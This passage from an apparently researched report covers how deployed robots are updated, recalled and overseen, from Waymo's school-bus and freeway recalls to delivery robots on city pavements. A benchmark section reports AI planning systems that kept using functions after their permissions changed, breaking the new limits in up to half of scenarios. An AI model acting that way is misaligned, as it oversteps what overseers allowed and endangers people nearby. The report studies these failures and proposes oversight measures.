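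1. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the recordings and reproduce the fault on a test robot. If the robots' laser scanners can't detect glass, adding this one door to the map will only hide the problem until the hospital installs another.
2. **Test for new faults.** They repeat the old tests, including tests of functions they didn't mean to change. A robot that has become better at detecting glass might start braking for shiny floors.
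3. **Release the update to a few robots.** At least one of them should work near a glass door, or the trial won't show whether the fix works.
4. **Watch them.** The manufacturer compares contacts, hard braking and requests for help with limits it set before the release.
5. **Extend the release or roll it back.** If the results stay within the limits, more robots get the update. If not, the first few return to the old version.

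A small release reveals only common faults. Five robots working ten hours a day complete 50 hours a day between them. To have a 95% chance of seeing a new fault at least once, the manufacturer needs about three times the average interval between occurrences:

fault once in 100 hours: 300 ÷ 50 = 6 days

fault once in 10,000 hours: 30,000 ÷ 50 = 600 days

With 100 robots, the rarer fault would take 30 days to find. The manufacturer can't limit an update to five robots for 600 days, so it should keep the old version ready for some time after the whole fleet has the new one.

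Rolling back also restores the original fault, so the hospital would have to keep the robots away from the glass door again. The rollback can also fail, for example if the update converted the robot's maps into a format that the old software can't read. Engineers should therefore test the rollback on one robot before they need to use it on a hundred.

### When a changed robot needs a fresh assessment

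The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if it meets all of these conditions:

- Somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine then needs new protective devices that involve changing its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

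Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the machine or the part affected. If a contractor bolts a tall medicine cabinet onto a courier robot, and the robot then needs ballast to stay upright, the contractor will probably have to assess the robot as if it were a new product.

Updates from the original manufacturer are harder to classify, because an update that the manufacturer planned in advance is not a substantial modification. The AI Act similarly treats a change as substantial only if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider set out beforehand in its technical documents.

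Without such an exemption, a learning robot might need a new assessment every day. But a plan that says only "the robot will improve its navigation" would cover almost anything. A useful plan would include limits that learning may not change, such as a top speed and a minimum distance from people, and a test that every new version must pass.

UN Regulation No. 156 has set rules on software updates for road vehicles since 2021. An authority must certify that the manufacturer has a proper system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that it is compatible with them, and record whether it affects anything that the authority approved or that the vehicles need for safe driving. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

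The regulation also covers over-the-air updates. The vehicle must have enough power to complete the installation, and if the installation fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering and tell users what will change. These requirements don't apply to hospital courier robots, but a hospital could write most of them into a purchase contract.

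Robots that learn in use don't fit either set of rules well. Both work best when a company makes changes one at a time and can describe them. A robot that learns on a ward can behave differently every week under the same version number. Each change may be too small to count as substantial, even if a hundred of them together make the robot much less cautious. It is also unclear what rolling back would mean, since somebody would have to decide which earlier state of the robot to restore.

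Central training, as with Moxi, avoids these problems. If a robot has to learn locally, its operator could save a copy of its learning every night and give the robot the same test every week. If the robot fails, the operator can restore the last copy that passed.

### A benchmark for upgrades and recovery

An upgrade can also cause trouble if the robot's planning software doesn't notice it and keeps using a function in a way that is no longer allowed. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested four planning systems in a household simulator. In 25 of the 125 scenarios, one of the robot's functions got a new version, had its permissions changed, or went out of use in the middle of a task. The robot had to notice the change, check the rest of its plan against the new permissions, and then continue safely or refuse.

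| Planning system | Noticed the upgrade | Broke the new permissions | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the actions it rates most feasible | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
| Considers only task success | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Writes its own control code | 40% | 47% | 0 | 100% |
| Considers task success, with added checks on permissions and versions | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |

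The safest system completed the fewest tasks, so a buyer who looked only at task completion would rank it last. Even that system adapted poorly to new permissions, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of checking an existing plan against them.

Another 25 scenarios tested recovery from faults such as a missed grasp or a blocked path. All four systems scored perfectly on keeping recovery local and asking for help only when appropriate, but they completed only 44% to 48% of the tasks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were not demanding enough. The systems mostly retried the failed action, which rarely broke a rule in the simulator. The perfect scores are not very reassuring, because a real robot that keeps retrying a jammed door could hurt someone on the other side.

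The upgrade results are more informative, but they also come from a simulator. Two of the systems were simplified imitations of published designs, and the researchers wrote both the rules and the added checks that enforced them. A system with no violations in 25 scenarios could still have a true violation rate of about 11%. A hospital could run a similar test by having the manufacturer change a function's permissions while a robot works in an empty corridor.

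### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recent corrections are unusually well documented, because the company has to file each recall with NHTSA.

The school bus fault came from a software update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test of the new prediction method alone could easily have missed the fault, which appeared only in combination with the older feature.

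Waymo's field monitoring picked up an event on 22 September that the company later recognised as the first known case of its cars passing a stopped school bus. Outsiders found the problem separately. A media report about a car in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation, described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Atlanta incident also prompted Austin's school district to review video from its bus cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district's drivers had reported nothing. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, an average of 1.5 a week, it told Waymo in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

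Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. It filed the recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December, after all of them had the fix.

The district complained that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter about the updates. This was weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still rolling it out. The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, and that it had received a 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts the count at 24 by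 mid-January, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another violation on 25 March.

The violations probably had more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August release, the earliest of which was from 25 September. But the district's count starts in the first week of classes in August, before most cars had that release, so the fix may not have addressed some of the violations.

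A violation on 12 January 2026 seems to have had another cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote adviser a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The adviser answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus. A better planner would have prevented this violation only if it had overridden the adviser's answer.

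On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a query into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The company replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Floods, construction zones and hand signals

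On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable but only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads where flooding was likely. Four days later the company decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, although it was still developing a permanent remedy.

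Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after the restriction, so the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The restriction covered only faster roads, and a limit of this kind depends on predicting where the water will be.

The cars also drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of them passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

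In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger described one of the May incidents, after which Waymo gave him three free rides. His car sped up among the construction signs, with police in the distance, and he told his fiancée that they were going to die.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company started installing it on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

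The failure happened again in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo's next recall filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says three cars entered an active closure on US 101 on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

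On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides, and lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. The company may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its taxis still run on ordinary streets. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), rules adopted in April allow the DMV to impose targeted restrictions like this one. In 2023 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. A targeted restriction is easier to justify early than a full suspension, because most of the service can continue.

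Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in other states, and on 19 November it filed two more recalls, one of which concerns the closed lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so its cars are staying off freeways for now.

The other recall followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, a car stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo installed an update between mid-September and 6 November. It filed the recall 13 days after finishing the update, which was too soon to tell whether the fix works in such a rare situation.

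### Checking whether a fix worked

Suppose a failure has been happening 1.5 times a week. If a fix did nothing at all, the chance of two weeks without a failure would be:

e^(−1.5 × 2) = 5%

Two clean weeks are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen, but they don't show by how much. A fix that only halved the rate would produce two clean weeks 22% of the time. By the rule of three, the number of clean weeks needed is:

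3 ÷ (old rate × share of failures that may remain)

| Reduction to be shown | Clean weeks needed |
|---|---|
| Any | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 99% | 200 |

If one failure occurs during the test, showing a 90% reduction takes about 32 weeks instead of 20.

These figures assume that the robots encounter the relevant situation as often as before. Weeks during a school holiday add no evidence about how the robots behave around school buses, because the buses aren't running. If the fleet doubles and meets twice as many buses, ten weeks without a failure provide as much evidence as 20 weeks would have with the original fleet.

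By this measure, Waymo's November 2025 fix had at best a partial effect. Austin's count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period that included about six weeks of school. At the old rate, the expected increase was nine, and an increase of five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in nine.

Waymo's later record is better. About 20 school weeks passed between the last known violation in March and NHTSA's query. If the cars met at least as many buses as before, and the cameras would have caught any violations, 20 weeks without a citation is roughly enough to show a 90% reduction from the old Austin rate. But later changes would account for most of that reduction, because violations had continued for four months after the original fix.

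Waymo should measure errors in construction zones differently, by dividing the number of closures its cars handled wrongly by the number they encountered. Five cars drove into construction zones on one day in April and seven on one day in May, so the entries were not independent. One confusing closure can cause every car that reaches it to make the same mistake.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, which related software changes the company might make in the next 120 days, and what process could lead it to ground its fleet. If Waymo failed to answer, NHTSA could fine it up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million. A hospital can't impose such fines, but it could ask its robot supplier similar questions after an incident.

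Engineers can learn something in less than 20 weeks by replaying the 19 recorded violations through the new software, or by parking a school bus on a test track and driving past it hundreds of times. Such tests can quickly show that a fix has failed, but they are less reliable at showing that it has worked, because the next real failure may not resemble the recorded ones.

### For and against correction after deployment

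Waymo's case shows how fast a company can act when it owns every vehicle. It updated 3,067 cars in 12 days without waiting for owners to bring them to a garage, and it restricted the fleet on the day of the flood. According to the company, the school bus fault and the closed freeway lanes caused no collisions. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road until they could handle every closure and flood, its passengers would have made many of their journeys with human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile.

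The case against Waymo's handling of faults is that it often needed more than one attempt to correct them. An update caused one fault, the freeway failures returned after a recall, and cars continued to pass school buses after a fix. Children and road workers bore much of the risk without benefiting from the service. The Austin school district asked for a restriction of about eight hours a day, and Waymo's overall safety record was not a good enough reason to refuse. The company could have offered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with school bus stops during those hours.

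Restrictions that removed the hazard completely worked better than updates. A car that stays off freeways, for example, can't enter a freeway construction zone. But five weeks without an incident during a suspension are not evidence that a fix works, because the cars haven't faced the hazard. Waymo should return to freeways in stages, first with a specialist behind the wheel, then with a few driverless cars on routes that include planned closures. It should carry passengers at full scale only after the cars have handled enough closures correctly.

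### The end of a robot's working life

A manufacturer may stop supporting a robot long before it wears out, which can make the robot impossible to correct. From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most connected products to tell buyers when support will end and to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The act deals with security, however, so a hospital that expects to use a robot for ten years should have a contract that guarantees safety updates and spare parts for that period.

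The contract won't help much if the manufacturer goes out of business. Moxie, a companion robot for children that is unrelated to the hospital courier Moxi, cost about $800 and relied on servers run by its maker, Embodied, to hold a conversation. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed, and that the robots would soon stop working. Some parents had to explain to upset children why their robot would no longer talk to them. Embodied then released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners with some technical skill run a replacement server at home.

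OpenMoxie was a good solution for a small robot that stays on a table. A heavier machine that drives around people can be more dangerous if it keeps working than if it stops, since nobody may be left to correct a new fault. A hospital should ask which functions will still work without the manufacturer's servers, and test the answer by disconnecting one robot. It can also have an independent firm hold the source code and the digital keys needed to install updates, and release them if the manufacturer closes. This helps only if the hospital can find engineers who understand the code.

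When a robot is resold, the manufacturer may not know who the new owner is and so can't warn them about a recall. The seller should register the transfer and pass on the robot's maintenance and incident records. The buyer should treat a new use, such as moving a courier robot from a hospital to a school, as a new deployment.

Worn parts can also invalidate limits that were correct when the robot was new. A courier robot that could stop in 1.1 metres needs 1.4 metres if wear reduces its braking force by a fifth, but its software may still start braking at the old distance. The operator should measure stopping distances regularly and take the robot out of service if it can't get replacement brakes.

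Before a robot leaves the hospital, staff have to deal with the data in its memory, which may include maps of wards, images of patients, and codes that open doors and call lifts. They should first copy any accident records that a court or investigator might need, then erase the memory and cancel the access codes. They should also get written confirmation that the manufacturer has deleted the copies on its servers. Staff should do the same for a robot kept in storage, because somebody may switch it on years later with old software and an outdated map.

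## Overseeing robots in public places

A hospital can train the staff who work around its courier robots, close a corridor or switch a robot off without asking another organisation. On a city pavement, the people near a robot have had no training and never agreed to its presence. Some are toddlers who may run at it, and others are blind or use wheelchairs and can't easily step aside. Several organisations share authority over the pavement, and often none of them knows much about the robots on it.

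Outdoor conditions also vary more than a test programme can cover. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within two days. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the engineer Vijay Kumar explains that winter dirt and snow make shelter glass easier for a robot to detect, and that rain can make it transparent. A robot that passes a shelter safely in winter could therefore hit it in spring.

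One of the robots belonged to Serve Robotics. The company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once, which was unusual because one sensor normally detects what another misses. If each sensor independently missed one obstacle in 1,000, all three would miss only one in a billion, but clean glass can cause several sensors to fail together. Serve now slows its robots near bus shelters. The other robot, from Coco Robotics, also had trouble detecting the glass, but a remote operator had decided to steer it through the shelter as well.

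### Bystanders and consent

On 14 October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, who had stood in front of an Uber Eats delivery robot and refused to move. Hunt (2026) reports in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* that Marvin was protesting against the loss of delivery jobs and plans to contest the disorderly conduct charge on free speech grounds.

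Marvin told CNN she thought she had more rights than the robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. In one respect she does, because Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians but makes them give way to people and cyclists in pedestrian areas, according to *Personal Delivery Devices* from PennDOT, the state transport department. That rule is less helpful when a person stands still on purpose than when a person and a robot both want to pass. The police based the charge on Marvin's refusal to obey them.

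Uber Eats lets customers decline delivery by robot, according to Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026), but pedestrians can avoid the robots only by staying off the street.

Pedestrians can't each consent to robots on a pavement, and supporters of the robots can point out that nobody asks them to consent to cars or bicycles either. The closest substitute is for a public body that residents can vote out to decide before the robots arrive, with the power to reverse its decision later. Consultation can have some effect. Chicago alderman Daniel La Spata asked whether people wanted the city's robot trial to expand in his ward, and received more than 750 responses. CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority* reports that nearly 84% strongly disagreed with sharing the pavement with robots, and that Coco then said it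 would stay within its existing area. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to respond, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the ward.

Better safety data would not resolve Marvin's main objection, because a robot that never touches anyone can still replace a delivery worker. A council can use monitoring to learn what the robots do, but it still has to decide whether it wants them.

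### What the field research covers

Pericle Salvini and colleagues argued in 2021 that ISO 13482:2014, the standard for personal care robots, was unsuitable for public spaces because it treated the hazards there as the same as those in homes and offices. They noted that it omitted crowds, social norms and people's misbehaviour. Any of these can cause problems for a robot that passes an ordinary collision test. In a dense crowd, for example, a robot that stops to avoid the person in front may trip the person behind.

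van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Service Robots*, make the same criticism. Their project in Brussels, "Robots and the City", lasted four months and combined a review of ethics and law with three workshops in October 2024. The 40 participants listed the city's problems, proposed robots to solve them and built cardboard prototypes. They raised crowds and vandalism several times as practical difficulties. When they watched demonstrations, they found quick movements unpredictable and trusted the robots less. They also wanted robots to address the cause of a problem and benefit the whole of society, which is a demanding test for a machine that delivers lunch.

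Half of the participants were civil servants, 35% came from industry and 15% from universities. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what officials and developers worry about, but they don't show how members of the public react when they come across a robot.

In 2025 Starship Technologies began running Sweden's first unaccompanied fleet of delivery robots in Södermalm, a Stockholm district with narrow pavements, heavy foot traffic, and icy, dark winters. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year study of the fleet. Researchers follow the robots, film their encounters with people, and then watch the recordings with Starship, the city and the national transport agency.

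The published lessons come from the first three months and describe problems the partners identified, but give no rates of collisions or obstruction. Swedish law puts the robots in the same class of motorised equipment as some motorbikes, so if the city banned that class from narrow streets to keep robots out, it would ban those motorbikes too. Christmas tree stalls changed the robots' routes. Nobody was sure who would be liable if an illegally placed shop sign caused a robot to hit something.

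Starship is a partner in the study and needs a permit from the transport agency, which is also a partner. Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge these power dynamics. The partnership gives the researchers access that outsiders would struggle to get, but it would be sensible for someone without a stake in the permit to check the final results.

### Finding out who is responsible

When Marvin blocked the robot in Philadelphia, Uber Eats had sold the delivery, Avride ran the robot, the state had authority over its operation, and city police dealt with the dispute. According to PennDOT's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, only the state transportation department can grant, suspend or revoke an operator's authorisation, so the city can't withdraw it when a resident complains.

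In Stockholm, the national agency assesses whether a trial is safe for traffic, and the city grants a separate permit as the local road authority. Pelikan and colleagues found that the city's process involved many parties and lacked clear internal guidelines.

*Make Room for Robots*, a summer 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, offers the best available remedy, though a modest one. It recommends that each city name a single point of contact for robot incidents, and that local officials and the emergency services have a standing channel for fleet-wide failures. The contact needs a written list of who can stop each fleet, who repairs damage and who answers at night. The list should also cover property owners, since a robot may leave the public pavement and cross a shopping centre's forecourt.

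It also helps to know whose robot it is. In Glendale, California, councillors said that robots appeared without warning and that at first they didn't know which company supplied them, according to MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'*. Serve said it had made over 17,000 deliveries in the city in a little more than a year and acknowledged that the city's leaders were caught off guard, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*.

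The councillors could have answered their question in a minute with a public register. Each robot needs a number in large print on its body that matches a register entry giving the operator, the permit and a staffed telephone line. Blind people can't read a printed number, so the robot should also be able to say it aloud on request. *FIT guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), a set of design guidelines from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, recommends that public robots also make human involvement visible and signal that they are regulated. Robots that are not regulated should not give that signal.

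### Incident reports and company data

The federal crash-reporting order does not cover American pavement robots, so Chicago resident Josh Robertson began collecting reports himself. His petition to pause the city's trial had gathered over 350 incident reports by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). By mid-April, more than 4,300 people had signed, and over a quarter of them had filed a report. The reported incidents included collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs.

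More than 1,000 reports justify an investigation, but they can't be used to calculate an incident rate. The people who filed them had signed a petition against the programme, several may have described the same event, and nobody has matched the reports to the hours the robots worked.

The companies' figures have gaps too. Serve says that over 99% of its Glendale deliveries "go off without a hitch". That allows for problems with up to 170 of 17,000 deliveries, and a problem could be anything from cold food to an injured pedestrian. Some events may not appear in a company's records. Robertson told CBS News that when a robot with bright headlights came towards him, he and his companions "instinctively got out of its way", but the robot's log could well show an uneventful trip.

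In December 2025 Chicago added a category for the robots to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints. This is the right kind of remedy because it is open to people who have no agreement with the company operating the robot. It would work better if the city had access to the company's data and could match each complaint with the robot's record from the same minute.

According to WBEZ, a local radio station, two Chicago city departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve, while Robertson's campaign is still asking the city to release data on safety and accessibility. Los Angeles requires operators to share data, but the city has less data on driverless cars. Mar Vista Community Council's *Community Impact Statement* (2026) describes proposals to find ways to obtain the cars' data and make companies report incidents accurately.

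Pelikan and colleagues warn that managing robots through data can take a lot of a municipality's resources. A small city could ask operators only for a one-page monthly report of hours worked, contacts with people, blocked routes, breakdowns and the time taken to clear them. It could then request full recordings of a few incidents to check the report's accuracy.

### Keeping the pavement passable

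During an earlier Starship trial at the University of Pittsburgh, a student who uses a wheelchair said that a robot had trapped her in the street by stopping at a kerb cut, the short ramp that lets wheelchairs get onto the pavement. Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* reports that Starship paused the trial and later resumed it.

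A robot standing on a curb ramp is a minor nuisance to most pedestrians, but it can be as dangerous as a moving robot to someone in a wheelchair, because she has to wait in traffic. A distance sensor might not reveal the problem, since the robot may never come close to touching her. Operators should mark every curb ramp on the map as a no-waiting zone and count each stop on one as a safety incident.

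Narrow pavements need a similar rule. American accessibility standards require a clear route at least 91 centimetres wide. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide breaks down on a pavement that is 1.5 metres wide:

1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 m

The remaining gap is too narrow even if the robot has stopped right against the wall. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 45 centimetres on each side, and even some people on foot will have to step into the road. A city could keep robots off pavements where one breakdown would block the route, and could easily identify these from a map of pavement widths.

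The City of West Hollywood's terms allow operators up to 25 minutes to respond to an incident. That may be reasonable for a robot stopped beside a wall with a flat battery, but it is too long for one blocking a ramp. The city could set a shorter limit for blocked ramps and doorways, and let passers-by push a stalled robot aside.

### Emergency crews, vandals and lost connections

When Waymo's taxis stalled during the San Francisco blackout, the city's emergency dispatchers struggled to locate the cars, and one dispatcher waited on hold for nearly an hour. A city official later asked whether first responders were supposed to act as roadside assistance for the company. Pavement robots are easier to move than cars, but the organiser of a petition in Chicago says residents have reported that some blocked emergency vehicles by behaving erratically at crossings.

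A firefighter needs to be able to stop a robot, move it and know that it won't start again. The simplest arrangement is a stop button that anyone can press, a release that lets the wheels turn freely, and a restart that only the operator can order. Fire crews should practise on each model before it enters service, so that they can find the release in smoke.

Vandals can use the same controls. People have kicked and overturned delivery robots in Philadelphia and damaged them in Sheffield. Avride's robots carry a pole about 76 centimetres high with a flag and a light. Business Insider Japan's *AI配送ロボットの普及を阻むのは、歩行者のいたずらや信号機？* reports that so many passers-by bent or broke the pole that the company had to redesign it. Making a robot tougher can create new hazards. The organiser of the Chicago petition described a robot's safety flag striking someone, and a stiffer pole could hurt more.

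A public stop button is worth having even though vandals may press it. Misuse would delay a delivery, but without the button a bystander may be unable to free a trapped child. Theft is a more serious concern with a wheel release, which lets people push the robot away, so an operator might fit an alarm that sounds when someone moves it far from where it stopped. The robot should also keep its wheels still while someone is lifting or kicking it, because driving off suddenly could injure someone else.

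The shared networks that robots rely on can fail for reasons unrelated to the robots. In 2016 a cyberattack overwhelmed the heating controllers in two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland. The controllers kept restarting, and residents had no heating for about a week in freezing weather. Issues in Science and Technology cites the case as a warning about robots that depend on such networks, and suggests that cities require security audits and ask operators to disclose what their robots depend on.

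The worst place for a delivery robot to lose its connection may be halfway across a road. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 8 seconds to cross a 12-metre road. If the connection fails after 4 seconds and the robot can only stop, it will stand in the middle of the traffic, much as Baidu's taxis did in Wuhan. A robot should start crossing only if it can reach the other side, or turn back, without help. City staff can test this on a closed street by cutting the connection at several points during a crossing.

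### Cameras and the privacy of passers-by

A robot's camera can show whether it hit a pedestrian or the pedestrian fell into it. It can do so only by filming everyone else as well. Suppose a robot passes two people a minute and works ten hours a day:

2 × 60 × 10 = 1,200 people a day

Chicago has about 100 delivery robots. If each filmed 120 passers-by an hour for ten hours a day, together they would film 120,000 a day, many of them repeatedly. If one person were injured in every 10,000 hours of work, the robots would film about 1.2 million passers-by for each injury that an investigator needed to see.

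**Legal basis.** In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a robot processes data that can identify someone, even if the operator encrypts it. The operator can't realistically ask everyone on a street for consent, so Van der Schoor and colleagues expect cities to rely on the public interest as their legal basis for using robots, and companies to rely on their legitimate interests. A company has to show that the filming is necessary and that its interest outweighs people's privacy. That balance depends on what people would reasonably expect, the nature of the data and the likely effect on them.

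Van der Schoor and colleagues think a robot that empties bins could probably be justified. A commercial delivery robot is harder to justify, though it clearly needs cameras to avoid people. Keeping the video to train new software is a separate purpose that needs its own justification. A strict regulator might not allow the company to keep the video, and the company would then learn more slowly from rare problems such as clean glass.

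The GDPR allows an operator to keep images from a robot's cameras only for as long as their purpose requires, and European data protection authorities expect stronger reasons for keeping surveillance video beyond 72 hours. Deleting all video after three days protects the privacy of nearly everyone recorded, but it can also destroy evidence of an injury. A pedestrian whose wrist is sore after a robot hits her may not see a doctor until the fourth day, and in the EU she generally has three years to claim damages from the manufacturer.

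If a robot saves video only after triggers such as hard braking, it won't keep a clip of a wheelchair user waiting in the road. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary video within three days but keep the relevant minutes when anyone complains. This works only if people know how to complain, so the number on the robot's body protects privacy as well as safety. Some evidence will still be lost, mainly of harm that people notice only after the video is deleted.

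Software can blur faces before the robot stores the video. Engineers could still study most movements, but investigators couldn't see where a person was looking, which may show whether she had noticed the robot. They would also find it harder to trace witnesses. If the blurring relies on the same detector that steers the robot, the face of anyone the robot failed to see would stay visible. An operator could use blurred video for routine work and keep a sealed original for the three days, to open only after an incident. Neither version is anonymous, because clothes, time and place can identify a person.

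**Police access.** In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Serve had given Los Angeles police footage from a robot that two men had tried to steal. Few people would object to a company reporting an attack on its own property. It is harder to decide when police should get footage of passers-by or of people protesting against the robots. Requiring a court order could delay a search for a missing child by hours, but handing over footage on request would let police use a delivery fleet as a network of moving cameras that no public body had approved.

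Cities already debate who should have access to data from fixed cameras. Butcher reports in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* that on the evening Glendale's council approved its robot trial, its most controversial item was the city's 82 cameras that read number plates. The council kept the cameras but decided to look for ways to limit access to their data. The same limits should apply to robots. Access could normally require a court order, except when there is immediate danger to life, and the operator could publish how many requests it received and granted.

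In June 2026 Los Angeles asked its engineers to report on using data from delivery robots to help manage the city's assets, according to Los Angeles City Council's *Adopted Budget Recommendation* (2026). Finding broken pavements this way could save money and help wheelchair users. But it also gives the city a reason to want more filming, so the city should collect only the location and a picture of the damage, without the people around it. Nearby Culver City plans to include limits on data collection and sharing in its agreements with operators, as Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* reports.

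### A shared framework and an unfinished standard

On 25 September 2025, people from government, industry, healthcare, urban planning and standards bodies met in Boston to discuss robots in public. The innovation centre MassRobotics hosted the workshop, and produced a summary with ASTM International, NIST and the Urban Robotics Foundation. It recommends four measures:

- registration and clear identification of robots;
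- basic safety requirements that specify outcomes;
- standard incident reports, supported by limited data from a recorder;
- operating rules that depend on the place, the time and how crowded it is.

An outcome-based rule might require a robot to stop before touching a child who steps out two metres ahead, and leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. Such a rule stays useful when technology changes, but somebody has to test whether robots meet it. Limiting the recorder data that operators must hand over protects privacy and trade secrets, but it can leave out part of an incident. In the Cruise case, the company's first video ended before the taxi dragged the pedestrian. The rule should therefore specify how many minutes of data from before and after an incident the operator must hand over.

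The summary rightly puts the burden of adapting on the robot rather than on bystanders. However, its list of participants doesn't mention disability groups, although the organisers later invited comments from accessibility advocates.

The four organisations' full report, *Robots in Public*, is dated 2026 in MassRobotics' *Reports and Studies*. The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) offered it free in April. According to the trade publication, the report covers the main points of failure in shared spaces, a practical framework, and why governance may be the biggest barrier to growth. Many Chicago residents want tighter restrictions on robots.

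The Urban Robotics Foundation is developing ISO 4448, a series of standards for mobile robots in public areas. Drafts include rules for standing aside and keeping a "shy distance" from people. ISO (2024) has published the overview, but most of the detailed work is unfinished. DIN's *ISO/WD TR 4448-2* and *ISO/AWI TS 4448-3* give the starting dates for the next two parts.

| Part | Subject | Status |
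|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview | Published as a technical report, August 2024 |
| 2 | How the robots will operate | Working draft; project began October 2025 |
| 3 | Anticipating risks at middle distance during a journey | Early draft; project began May 2026 |
| 7 | Behaviour on pavements and other human pathways | ISO received the proposal in May 2024 |

Part 1 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so a supplier can't meaningfully claim to comply with it. Part 7 matters most to pedestrians. Until it is ready, a city can copy useful ideas from the drafts into its permits, which would make them binding on the operators there.

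### What cities can see and stop

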